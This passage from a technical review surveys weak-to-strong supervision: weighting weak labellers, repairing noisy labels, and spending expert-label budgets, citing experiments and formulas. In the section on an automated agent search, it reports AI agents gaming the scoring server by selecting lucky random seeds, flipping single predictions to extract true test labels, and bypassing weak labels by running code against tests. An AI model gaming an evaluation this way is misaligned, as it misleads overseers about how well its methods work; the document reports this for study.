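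Li and Cai call such labels anchors and prove a general version of this result. Choosing weights for m supervisors means estimating at most m − 1 unknown quantities, and the expected extra error is at most proportional to that number divided by the number of clean labels. With five supervisors there are at most four unknowns, even if the student's representation has thousands of dimensions. Exact equations for how each supervisor had learned could reduce the number further, but developers don't have such equations for people or language models.

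Both supervisors include z in their scores, although the true score does not depend on it, so even a perfectly weighted average of their scores includes z too. This shared mistake accounts for half of the remaining error of 2. The other half is A, which comes from the student's inability to use v. A student trained only on clean labels would, with enough of them, reach an error of 1.

A shared mistake therefore limits how long weak labels remain useful. Li and Cai estimate that using clean labels only to weight the supervisors stops being better than training on the clean labels alone at about

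n = σ²(D − d) / R

clean labels. Here σ² is the noise in the clean labels, D is roughly the number of quantities the student would have to learn from clean labels alone, d is the number it takes to choose the weights, and R is the error that even the best weighting passes on. Suppose σ² is 1, D is 200, d is 4 and R is 0.2. The crossover comes at about 980 clean labels, and halving R would double it to 1,960, much as in the invented budget model earlier. The formula doesn't cover a developer who goes on to train the student on the clean labels as well, as Mallen and Belrose did. That could also correct a shared mistake like z, so weak labels might stay useful for longer.

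All these results assume squared error and a linear learner, for which training on a blend of two sets of labels gives the same blend of the students trained on each set separately. A last layer trained on frozen features fits this description if the training settings stay fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't, because it changes the features. The assumptions also exclude the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, and early stopping when the developer picks a separate stopping point for each set of labels. The formulas therefore don't apply directly to most language model experiments.

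A more complicated learner would face the same difficulty in the two-worlds example, because it would have no more information about the truth. But a pretrained model may have more information, if it learned something in pretraining that makes one world more plausible than the other.

### Mixing two biased sources

Adding a second kind of weak label doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) study a developer who combines two flawed sources. Suppose the developer wants a chatbot that answers in a particular persona. A strong model answers accurately but uses the persona only some of the time, while a weak model always uses the persona but gets facts wrong. They prove that training on both sources doesn't in general yield a consistent estimate, meaning one that converges on the right answers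 as the number of examples grows. The two biases could cancel if they were opposite and the developer weighted them correctly, but the developer couldn't count on that. Mixing weak labels with correct ones is different, because the correct ones show which way the weak ones are biased.

The same paper examines label refinement, in which the strong model is given examples with weak labels and writes new labels. This also leaves some error, however much data there is, because the weak examples make the right persona more likely but don't completely rule out the others.

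Somerstep and colleagues describe a procedure that converges on the right answers without any clean labels. It groups the strong model's answers by persona and finds the group that most resembles the weak labels. They tested a version of it with GPT-4o-mini as the strong model and weak labels from four small open models. Training on the weak labels made the answers less accurate. Refinement kept them accurate but only partly transferred the persona, while the grouping procedure transferred the persona and kept the answers accurate.

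The proof assumes that the groups are distinguishable and that each weak group resembles its own strong counterpart more than any other. Somerstep and colleagues call the procedure idealised and think it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. A developer would probably also need some clean labels to check these assumptions.

### Clean labels as a check

More weak labels or unlabelled examples won't reliably expose a systematic error that the student can represent. Clean labels are therefore most useful for checking for this kind of error, and very few can be enough. Suppose weak labels mark 80% of test files as vulnerable, but an expert examines ten random test files and finds that all ten are secure. If 80% of the files were vulnerable, that would happen about once in ten million times.

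Burns and colleagues' results suggest that high-quality labels can also help in deciding when to stop training. On the language tasks, stopping at the point of highest true accuracy raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end, and by about 0.10 compared with stopping according to weak labels. A real developer should expect at most these gains, because Burns and colleagues picked the stopping point using the test questions themselves. Even so, the results suggest that some high-quality labels may be more useful for validation than for training, at least when the student is much stronger than its labellers.

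The other use is correcting the student after it has trained on weak labels. Burns and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the student's final features using ground-truth labels. The classifier was right 72% of the time when the student had no fine-tuning, and 78% when it had first trained on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole student on ground truth gave 82%. Training on weak labels had made the true answer easier to recover from the student's features, even though it also taught the student some wrong answers. This supports training on weak labels first and clean ones afterwards, though the experiment doesn't show how few clean labels would be enough.

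Because results vary so much between tasks, EleutherAI concludes more generally that even if a model generalizes the way its developers want, they still need labels more reliable than its training labels to verify that it did. Good results on language tasks, for instance, would have been a poor guide to reward modelling.

A check works only if it covers the examples where the labels are wrong. Li and Cai show that randomly chosen clean labels can miss rare kinds of example entirely, and that this can do a lot of harm if the answers for those examples differ greatly from what the developer expects. If a kind of code makes up 1% of the data, 100 random clean labels will include no example of it 37% of the time.

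## Repairing cheap labels without buying more

A developer who has spent the labelling budget can still use computation to repair the weak labels. The strong model may have learned enough in pretraining to correct some of them. Other clues to errors are who gave each label and, if a small model produced it, that model's internal activity. None of these clues reliably exposes a mistake that the labellers and the strong model share, so a developer still needs some clean labels. Most repair methods also use ground-truth labels to train a filter or choose settings, and these should be counted in the budget.

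### A search by AI agents

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak labeller and Qwen3-4B-Base, a model eight times as large, as the student. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. On a similar task, Burns and colleagues typically reached a PGR of only about 0.1.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including plain training on weak labels and training only on the labels the weak model was confident about. The best reached a PGR of 0.23. The researchers then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, running as agents that could devise methods, run experiments and share their findings. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000.

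One of the agents' simple methods, which scored 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the labels the weak model was most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. Two others scored higher by changing the labels or discarding some of them.

### Weighing each label against the strong model's opinion

The method that scored 0.78 treats each weak label as evidence about the right answer and combines it with what the strong model already believes:

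1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which answer is better. Use several wordings, and show the two answers in both orders. Each time, record the margin by which the model favours one answer.
2. Describe each example by four features: the weak labeller's confidence, the strong model's average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether the strong model agrees with the weak label.
3. Fit a formula that estimates from these features how often the labeller picks A when A is better, and how often when B is better. The true answers are unknown, so choose the version that makes the observed weak labels most probable.
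4. Use Bayes's rule to combine the estimated error rates with the strong model's opinion, which gives a probability for each answer.
5. Train the student on these probabilities, use its predictions to refit the formula, and recompute the probabilities. Do this twice.

Say the strong model gives A a 70% chance of being better, but the weak label is B. The formula estimates that, on examples like this one, the labeller picks B 80% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The weight for A is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and the weight for B is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the student trains on a 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.24) = 54% chance that A is better. If the labeller were more reliable, picking B 90% of the time when B is better and 10% of the time when A is better, that chance would fall to 21%, and B would remain the more likely answer.

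The method needs no clean labels to run, but it depends on the strong model favouring one answer over the other. If the strong model gives each answer a probability of 50%, Bayes's rule can make a label less certain but can't reverse it, provided the labeller is better than chance. When the labeller and the strong model make the same mistake, the method assigns the wrong answer a higher probability.

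### Keeping the labels that fit

The method that scored 0.75 discards half of the labels. It starts with the strong model's internal representation of each example, in which similar examples tend to lie close together. It then gives each weak label four scores:

- how well a simple classifier, trained on other examples, can predict the label from the representation
- how many of the nearest examples have the same label
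- how close the nearest examples are
- how close the weak labeller's confidence is to about 89%, on the theory that higher confidence may come from a shortcut and lower confidence from noise

A weighted sum of the scores ranks the labels. The student trains on the top half, with equal numbers of each answer.

The agents called this method Overlap Density. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) had already used that name for how many examples contain both an easy pattern, which the weak model can learn, and a hard one, which only the strong model can. The weak model can label such examples correctly from the easy pattern, and the strong model can then learn the hard pattern from them. The agents' scores instead measure how well a label fits its surroundings.

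If the errors are random, the (1 − 2η)² rule implies that discarding half the labels helps only when the remaining labels are worth, on average, more than twice as much as those in the full set. The half kept from a 70% accurate set would have to be more than 78% accurate, and the half kept from an 80% accurate set would have to be more than 92% accurate.

The method should be good at finding random errors, because they look out of place, but it could easily miss systematic ones. For example, if a labeller marks all test files as vulnerable, the classifier can predict those labels and neighbouring test files share them, so the wrong labels get high scores.

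### How well the agents' methods carry over

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to two new tasks, judging mathematics solutions and judging code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. This method relied heavily on the strong model's answers before training, which were much worse for code.

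Wen and colleagues also tried the posterior method, which is based on Bayes's rule, on production data about which chatbot answers are more helpful, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the student. The best version gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that they failed to draw those preferences out, because they asked the model for only a single letter and didn't let it reason first.

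The PGR of 0.97 probably overstates what a developer without ground truth could achieve. The agents couldn't see the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against those labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set was in effect a validation set. The agents therefore used ground truth indirectly to choose among methods and settings, even when the chosen method doesn't need it to run.

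Some agents got more information from the scoring server than the researchers intended. They tried many random seeds and kept the model that scored best by chance, or changed the prediction for one test example and watched the score to find out its true label. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was very low, such as ten over hundreds of hours. On mathematics and code, the agents also bypassed the weak labels, for instance by running the code against tests. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

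A developer could run the search on a task with ground truth and use the winning method on a task without it, but the results on code and production data show that this can be unreliable. The search would also cost more than the labels it saves unless the developer needs a great many labels or can reuse the method. If an expert takes five hours to assess a security flaw and charges $100 an hour, $18,000 would buy 36 careful labels.

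Later work still needs reliable scores. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that train models to avoid known problems such as deception and sycophancy, and it again uses benchmarks chosen in advance to judge whether a fix works.

### Filters trained on another task's answers

A developer with no correct labels for the task at hand may have plenty for a related one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) uses such labels to learn when the strong model should overrule a weak label. The strong model first answers school science questions from the ARC dataset, and the answer key shows which ones it got right. It then learns to predict, from the question alone, whether it will answer correctly.

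On the target task, the strong model's answer replaces the weak label wherever the strong model is more than 80% confident. Each remaining weak label becomes a mix of 90% its old value and 10% a weighted average of the labels of similar questions. This can reverse a label only if the weak model was almost undecided. For example, a label with a probability of 56% stays above 50% even if every similar question has the opposite label.

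Lang and colleagues tested this with a 1.8-billion-weight labeller and a 14-billion-weight student. The fourth column below gives results for a student that also learned to predict its own knowledge on ARC but kept all the weak labels.

| Dataset | Weak labeller | Plain training on weak labels | With ARC training, no labels replaced | Full method | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
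| BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

The full method raised PGR from 0.45 to 0.71 on SciQ, from 0.18 to 0.41 on BoolQ and from 0.21 to 0.45 on CosmosQA. But on SciQ and BoolQ, at least two thirds of the gain came from the extra training on ARC, before the method had repaired any labels. On BoolQ, a different training loss that needs no clean labels did nearly as well (83.3%).

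The clean labels here are the answers to the few thousand questions in the ARC training set. A classifier trained on them doesn't work on every dataset. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random question the model can answer above a random one it can't, so 0.5 is chance. The ARC classifier scored 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but only 0.48 on school mathematics problems, where it would replace weak labels more or less at random.

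*Trust Functions* instead uses a small network to estimate the probability that the weak labeller's answer is right, based on the activity in the labeller's last layer as it finishes the answer. The researchers trained this network on questions with known answers, used it to rank the weak labels for the target task, and trained the student on the highest-ranked ones. The table compares this with training on the same number of correct labels or unfiltered weak labels.

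| Task and student | Before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five question sets, OLMo2 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Five question sets, Qwen3 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2 13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

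The filter helped OLMo2 a lot on the question sets, but the Qwen3 students had already gained most of what they could from unfiltered labels. On chess, Qwen3 14B did better with trusted labels than with correct ones, mainly because of which puzzles the filter selected. When the researchers kept those puzzles but replaced the weak labels with the official solutions, accuracy hardly changed (43.6%).

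These comparisons don't count the labels used to train the filter. For the question sets, the filter was trained on about 100,000 correct answers from MMLU, while each student trained on at most 2,000 examples. For competition mathematics, it was trained on about 7,500 problems from an easier collection. Such labels are free when a public benchmark already contains them, but no comparable collection may exist for a task like finding new kinds of security flaws. Training on fewer labels makes the filter worse. On chess, its AUC was 0.76 with 100 labels, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

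The filter's results on the question sets may also overstate how well it works. With the Qwen3 labeller, its AUC was above 0.99 on ARC and OpenBookQA, but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. MMLU's training file contains about 100,000 questions from existing collections, including ARC and OpenBookQA. If the researchers used that file, the filter may have learned the answers to some of the questions it later scored. The filter also failed when the type of task changed, with one trained on chess reaching an AUC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions.

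Finally, the developer must decide how many labels to keep. In the question-set experiments, the researchers set this number by counting how many weak labels were correct, which takes ground truth for the target task. They also propose a cheaper rule: label a random sample correctly, then choose the lowest trust threshold at which

observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

stays below the error rate the developer will accept. Here n is the number of labels in the sample above the threshold and δ is the chance that the bound fails. To accept at most 10% errors with δ = 0.05, n must be at least 150 even if every one of those labels is right. The threshold in the researchers' example kept 16% of the examples, so the sample would need about 930 clean labels, and somewhat more to allow for trying several thresholds.

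### Learning which labellers to trust

When the weak labels come from people, a record of who gave each one costs almost nothing. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, use it to estimate each annotator's reliability while they fine-tune the model. They assume that

P(label) = β × P(label according to the model) + (1 − β) / K

where K is the number of possible labels and β is the annotator's reliability, from 0 for someone who guesses to 1 for a perfect expert. Training adjusts the model and every β together to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

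Suppose the model gives a piece of code a 10% chance of being vulnerable, and an annotator marks it as vulnerable. If the annotator's β is 1, the predicted probability of that label was only 10%, so the label pushes the model hard towards "vulnerable". If β is 0.1, the predicted probability was 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 46%. The label then likely carries little information, so it hardly changes the model.

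The method needs no clean labels and, like the earlier one by Khetan and colleagues, works with a single label per example. On Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had checked for personal attacks, the method reached 92.4% with a model of 250 million weights, compared with 84.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same labels and 96.3% for fine-tuning on correct ones. With every worker's label for each comment, it reached 93.5%, compared with 84.9% for majority voting and 91.6% for a standard method that estimates workers' error rates before training.

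The choice of workers probably exaggerates these gains. Ghiasvand and colleagues picked the 150 workers whose answers best matched the correct labels and the 150 whose answers matched them least. On a dataset labelled by trained raters of similar quality, the method gained at most 0.4 points with one label per example.

Reliability is also harder to estimate when there are only two possible labels. In one simulation, an annotator who was right 90% of the time got a β of 0.28. Because β is the same for every example, it can't represent a reviewer who is reliable except on test code. If all the reviewers share that weakness, the model can learn their mistake, which then raises their estimated reliability.

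### Choosing between old and new answers

Iterative label refinement works on written answers as well as fixed labels. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, start with unreliable demonstrations and improve them in rounds:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each.
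2. Have each copy write new answers for the half it didn't train on, where it can't simply repeat memorised mistakes.
3. Ask a weak judge to compare the old and new answers.
4. Replace the old answer where the judge prefers the new one, but change at most 15% of the answers per round, starting with the judge's most confident choices.
5. Train a fresh model on the revised demonstrations.

In simulations with small models as supervisors, this worked better than DPO on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction following. DPO gained little or nothing. It had to stay close to the starting model to avoid learning the judge's errors, but that model had already learned the errors in the demonstrations.

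Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with hurried crowdworkers, who wrote 1,000 demonstrations, spending one to two minutes on each. The workers then made 1,000 comparisons in each of two rounds, spending 30 to 60 seconds on each comparison. In both rounds, they preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence for more than 20% of the questions. The refined model kept improving, while DPO either levelled off or, when kept very close to the starting model, improved only slowly.

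Refinement used no clean demonstrations in this study, but it needed more human work. The comparisons took 17 to 33 hours in total, about as long as the original demonstrations. The simulations did use clean labels, because the small supervisors had trained on half of each dataset's ground truth, about 4,250 solutions for mathematics.

The judge's comparisons are essential, since performance fell on every task when the researchers replaced 15% of the answers each round without them. They argue that the demonstrations improve as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time, but the new answers must also be good enough. Suppose 80% of the old answers and 50% of the new ones are correct, independently of each other, and the judge is right 60% of the time when exactly one is correct. If the developer follows every verdict, 6% of the answers change from wrong to right and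 16% change from right to wrong, so accuracy falls from 80% to 70%.

A developer can't rule this out without some reliable labels. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) uses a small clean dataset to keep errors from accumulating as a classifier and a label corrector improve each other in turn.

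## Choosing which examples get the expensive label

A developer who pays for reliable labels has to decide which examples get them. Suppose 1,000 weak labels for code are 80% accurate, with random errors, and the developer can afford 100 expert labels. By the (1 − 2η)² rule, the weak labels are equivalent to 360 clean ones. The table shows the whole set's value in clean labels after the expert has finished.

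| Use of the 100 expert labels | Weak labels corrected | Worth of the whole set, in clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label new examples | 0 | 460 |
| Recheck old examples at random | 20 | 424 |
| Recheck suspect examples, 57% of them mislabelled | 57 | 519 |

Rechecking suspect labels is the best choice here, and it remains better than labelling new examples as long as more than about 35% of the suspect labels are wrong. Rechecking at random does worst because each expert label replaces a weak one that was probably right. The calculation assumes that the remaining errors are random and that new examples cost nothing.

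The simplest way to choose examples is uncertainty sampling, which selects those the model is unsure about. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, it gained two points at one budget and nothing at the others. A developer who already has weak labels can instead select examples where the model disagrees with the label. If the model gives a function a 95% chance of being secure and the weak label is "vulnerable", uncertainty sampling would skip the function, but the disagreement method would select it. A third method is to train a router, a separate model that predicts where an expert's label would differ from the weak one.

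### Rechecking suspect labels

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, tested the disagreement rule on a budget of 12,000 crowdworker labels. They compared three ways to spend it:

- one label on each of 12,000 examples
- three labels on each of 4,000 examples, with a majority vote
- one label on each of 10,000 examples, then two more on each of the 1,000 most suspect

They simulated the purchases by drawing from the several labels per example that public datasets already contained. Their best method for finding suspects, the large-loss rule, works as follows:

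1. Train a model on the 10,000 single labels, and stop when its score on separate development data has not improved for three passes. Models tend to fit correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later, so at this point the wrong labels should still look surprising.
2. Rank the examples by loss, which is largest where the model gives the label a low probability.
3. Buy two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples with the largest loss, and take the majority of the three.
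4. Continue training the model on these 1,000 examples and the other 9,000.

The scores below are averages over three models, or two for question answering. The last column shows what 12,000 examples with the datasets' own reference labels would have achieved, ignoring the budget.

| Task | 12,000 single labels | 4,000 triple labels | 10,000 single labels, 1,000 rechecked | 12,000 reference labels |
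|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Natural language inference | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

Triple labels did worst on every task, as the theory of single and repeated labels would predict. Rechecking beat single labels by only 0.1 to 0.7 points. The standard deviation between random seeds was about 0.5 points on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on question answering. Averaging over seeds and models reduces that noise, but a gain of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. With the largest model, rechecking lowered the score on offensive language from 86.0 to 85.4.

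Even perfect labels would have added at most 1.5 points. A method that needs no extra labels, and learns how often labellers confuse one class with another, scored slightly higher than rechecking on offensive language (81.8) and inference (59.2). It did worse on sentiment, and it can't handle question answering, where the answer is a passage of text.

A comparison with random rechecking gives better evidence that the selection works. Chen and colleagues used the same 2,000 extra labels on randomly chosen examples, with a model of 82 million weights. Random rechecking scored 0.5 to 1.4 points below single labels on all four tasks, while the large-loss rule scored slightly above single labels. On sentiment, about 57% of the examples that the rule selected were truly mislabelled. The experimenters later found that rechecking 2,000 of 8,000 examples would have worked better on that task than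 rechecking 1,000 of 10,000.

These results are from 2021, and the largest model had 750 million weights. The rechecks were more votes from crowdworkers, so an expert might have corrected more of the suspect labels. But the large-loss rule, like the agents' Overlap Density filter, could easily miss systematic errors, in which case the expert would never see those labels.

### Dividing preference pairs between people and an AI judge

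An AI judge can supply weak labels for pairs of chatbot answers, leaving people to check the doubtful ones. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to decide which pairs those are:

1. GPT-4o picks the better answer in every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these choices. The developer then ranks the pairs by how strongly it agrees with GPT-4o.
3. Where the reward model strongly disagrees, the developer reverses GPT-4o's choice without asking anyone. People label the pairs where the disagreement is milder.
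4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels most likely to be right. The developer leaves out the doubtful AI labels, then repeats the process from the ranking onwards.

On 161,000 pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-4o's choices were 74.7% accurate. With human labels for 6% of the pairs, a reward model reached 89.6%. On 93,000 pairs of summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues then used the reward models to label all the pairs and trained a chatbot on the results. The table shows how often another AI judge preferred the chatbot's answers after this training to its answers before.

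| Source of the preference labels | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Selection may not explain all of the gain over random pairs. When Xu and colleagues stopped repeating the human labels and removing doubtful AI labels, five rounds of selected human labels raised accuracy on chatbot answers only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. They describe the comparison with random pairs as simply mixing the human labels in with GPT-4o's, so some of the advantage could come from giving the human labels more weight.

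The labels that stood in for human answers in these experiments were also more reliable than real people's answers. The human labels in both datasets contain many mistakes, and Xu and colleagues found that these mistakes cluster among the hard pairs that their method sends to people. To avoid what they considered an unfair penalty, they trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed the ones it disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels for chatbot answers and 20% for summaries. They treated the corrected labels as ground truth throughout. This probably made the task easier, since the corrected labels follow a pattern that a reward model can learn. A developer who asks real people about the same pairs would get many wrong answers.

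### Predicting where the expert will differ

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, consider a hospital where a physician or, more cheaply, a resident can label medical images. They propose a difference classifier that predicts which images the two would label differently. The physician labels those images and the resident labels the rest.

The router can make two kinds of mistake. If it predicts a disagreement where there is none, the hospital wastes some of the physician's time. If it predicts agreement where the resident and physician would differ, the resident's wrong label goes into the training data. These wrong labels are concentrated in the kinds of image the router misjudges, so more data doesn't remove them. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore train the router to keep the second kind of mistake very rare, and only then to minimise the number of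 images it sends to the physician.

Training the router also requires labels from the physician. The number needed grows in proportion to d/ε, where d measures how complicated the router is and ε is the extra error that the hospital will accept in the finished model. Zhang and Chaudhuri reduce this number by training the router only on images whose diagnosis is still in doubt, because the earlier labels already determine the other diagnoses. If a tenth of the images are in doubt, the router needs about a tenth as many labels. The method saves the most physician labels when the resident is right about a good share of the borderline images. If the resident is mostly wrong about them, it may save none compared with asking the physician alone.

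The guarantee requires that some router of the chosen type can predict the disagreements well. In *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler*, Yifang Chen (2022) calls this a strong assumption and gives an algorithm that avoids it by testing the quality of the weak labels as it runs.

The cost of training the router also matters. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling products in online shops. The system estimates whether a language model can label a case directly, would do better after reasoning, or is unreliable either way, in which case a person decides. The company had to collect human labels before launch anyway, so the router could train on them at no extra cost. The paper states that its comparison doesn't show the method to be preferable when all the labels have to be bought.

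Some routers need less training because they rely on the AI judge's confidence. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes one that passes a case on when the first judge isn't confident and aims to guarantee a chosen rate of agreement with people. If people share a misconception, the judge can reach that rate and still be wrong.

### Choosing among experts

When experts differ in price and knowledge, the developer has to choose whom to ask as well as what to ask about. Wu, Moraffah and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget*, using questions from 2024 papers on sepsis and cancer. They kept only questions that Llama 2 7B couldn't answer, so the experiment is about teaching new facts rather than eliciting known ones. The experts were simulations of 20 authors, priced at 10 to 50 cents per answer.

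Their method first learns to match questions with experts. It knows that the author of a paper can answer questions about it, but it treats every other pairing as unknown rather than as a mismatch. It then learns to pick questions and experts together, with a reward that rises with the model's improvement and the variety of the questions, and falls with the cost. The results for a $100 budget were:

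| How the method assigns questions | Answers bought | Test answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| To a random expert | 312 | 7.9% |
| To the cheapest expert | 1,000 | 12.1% |
| To the best-matching expert | 508 | 12.1% |
| By the full method | 632 | 18.2% |

Using the cheapest experts yielded the most answers but not the best model. The full method did better, but it also chose different questions, so its lead isn't due to the choice of experts alone. With another way of choosing questions, the model trained on the cheapest experts' answers scored 14.2%. Training on every available answer, regardless of cost, gave 22.1%. In a trial with one doctor and four PhD students, the full method scored 15.2% and the best alternative scored 12.5%.

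The simulation assumes that an expert either can or can't answer a question. GPT-4o decided which questions each expert could answer by reading that expert's publications, and the simulation doesn't include qualified experts making mistakes. The $100 also excludes the validation answers that the method needs to measure the model's improvement. Answers to all 4,722 validation questions would cost at least $472 at the experts' own prices.

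### Spending the budget on harder questions

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Budgeted Adaptation of Large Language Models*, consider a model that receives questions one at a time and must decide whether to buy each answer. For every possible answer, it keeps an upper and a lower estimate of how good that answer is. It buys the correct answer if the gap between the highest upper estimate and the lowest lower estimate exceeds

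c / √(1 + q)

where q is the number of answers it has bought so far and c is a constant that the developer sets.

The gap is large when the estimates are vague, but also when the model is certain that one answer is much better than another. It is small only when all the answers look about equally good, so choosing the wrong one should matter little. Using the gap to decide when to ask is therefore not quite the same as asking when the model is unsure.

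Wang and colleagues give an upper bound on regret, the total amount by which the chosen answers fall short of the best ones. With a budget of B labels and d features per answer, the bound grows roughly as √(dB) + c√B. Their proof seems to have a gap. After 99 purchases the threshold is c/10, so each skipped question can add up to c/10 to the regret. A thousand skipped questions could therefore add 100c, but the proof allows only about 20c for all of them. The bound also assumes that any errors in the feedback are random, and the algorithm treats every label it buys as ground truth.

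In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on medical exam questions. It scored 59.2% with all the labels, 57.2% with a quarter of them and 55.9% with a tenth. They compared their rule with random choice only on artificial data, where the rule did far better. The exam results therefore don't show that selection helped, since a random tenth (about 1,000 labels) might have elicited most of what the model knew.

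The evidence for choosing hard questions is clearer when a model learns from reward. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained three models with GRPO, a method in which the model answers each question several times and learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts. The model learns nothing from a question if its attempts are all right or all wrong. Training on the hardest tenth of the problems in GSM8K improved accuracy by 34 to 39 points, compared with 3 to 15 points for the easiest tenth.

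A random tenth, which is what a developer would otherwise buy, improved accuracy by 29 to 36 points, so choosing the hardest problems added one to five points. Pikus and colleagues measured difficulty by checking the model's attempts against the answer key, so they already had the labels that the selection was supposed to save. A developer without an answer key would need a substitute, such as how often the model's attempts agree, and might lose some of the gain. The hardest problems could also be useless for a model that never solves them.

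### Costs that accuracy tables leave out

All these methods except random choice need a model that has already learned something about the task, so the expert has to wait for it. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people who work on language technology. Those who had run projects in which a model chose what people should label reported waits between rounds ranging from under a minute to a week. More than half said they would accept a day. A day may not matter to a developer whose experts take that long over each label, but the waits add up over many rounds. Xu and colleagues found in their experiments that buying human labels in several rounds raised accuracy by up to 4.2 points over buying them all at once, and they recommend about two batches as a compromise.

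The chosen examples also tend to take longer to label. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) notes that most studies assume every label costs the same, even though selection favours difficult and ambiguous examples, and it recommends measuring the time people spend labelling. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) published such timings in *dopanim* for 20 people who identified photographs of animals that are easily mistaken for one another, so researchers can test selection methods against real labelling times.

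For code, the extra time per label could be hours. In the example at the start of this section, suppose a suspect function takes the expert twice as long as an ordinary one. The budget then covers 50 suspects instead of 100, and the whole set is worth about 438 clean labels, less than the 460 from labelling new examples. Rechecking suspects is better than labelling new examples only if each suspect takes no more than about 1.6 times as long as an ordinary function.

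People are more likely to mislabel hard examples, even with the extra time. In the animal photographs, most mistakes came from confusing species that look alike, and the labels were only 67% accurate overall. The practitioners who responded to Romberg and colleagues named hard cases as their biggest obstacle. The experiments above that treat the expensive label as ground truth don't account for these errors. If the expert mislabels a fifth of the suspect examples, some of the "corrections" will replace a right label with a wrong one, and the developer will trust those labels more than the ones they replaced.

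Finally, the selected examples no longer represent the task. In Google's expert-labelled set of advertisements, for example, the share of violations was eight times that in the crowdworkers' set. A model trained mainly on such examples may expect violations too often, and accuracy measured on them is misleading. Some practitioners in the survey gave this sampling bias as a reason selection had worked less well than they hoped, and the same number blamed dependence on a particular model. That dependence may be less of a problem for rechecked labels. When Chen and colleagues used one model to find suspect labels and trained another on the corrected labels, scores changed by at most 0.5 points.

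A developer can correct for the bias by choosing examples at random but with unequal probabilities. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) does this for comparisons between language models, and sets a minimum probability so that every comparison has some chance of reaching a person. Suppose the developer wants to estimate how many of the 1,000 weak labels from the earlier example are wrong. The expert checks each of the 100 suspects with 50% probability and each of the other 900 with 5% probability, and finds 28 errors among 50 suspects and 7 among 45 others. The raw error rate among the checked labels is 37% (35 out of 95), but each checked suspect represents two suspects and each of the other checked labels represents 20, so the estimated number of errors is 28 × 2 + 7 × 20 = 196, close to the true 200. If the expert had checked only suspects, weighting could not have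 accounted for the errors among the rest.

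## What is known about labels from real people

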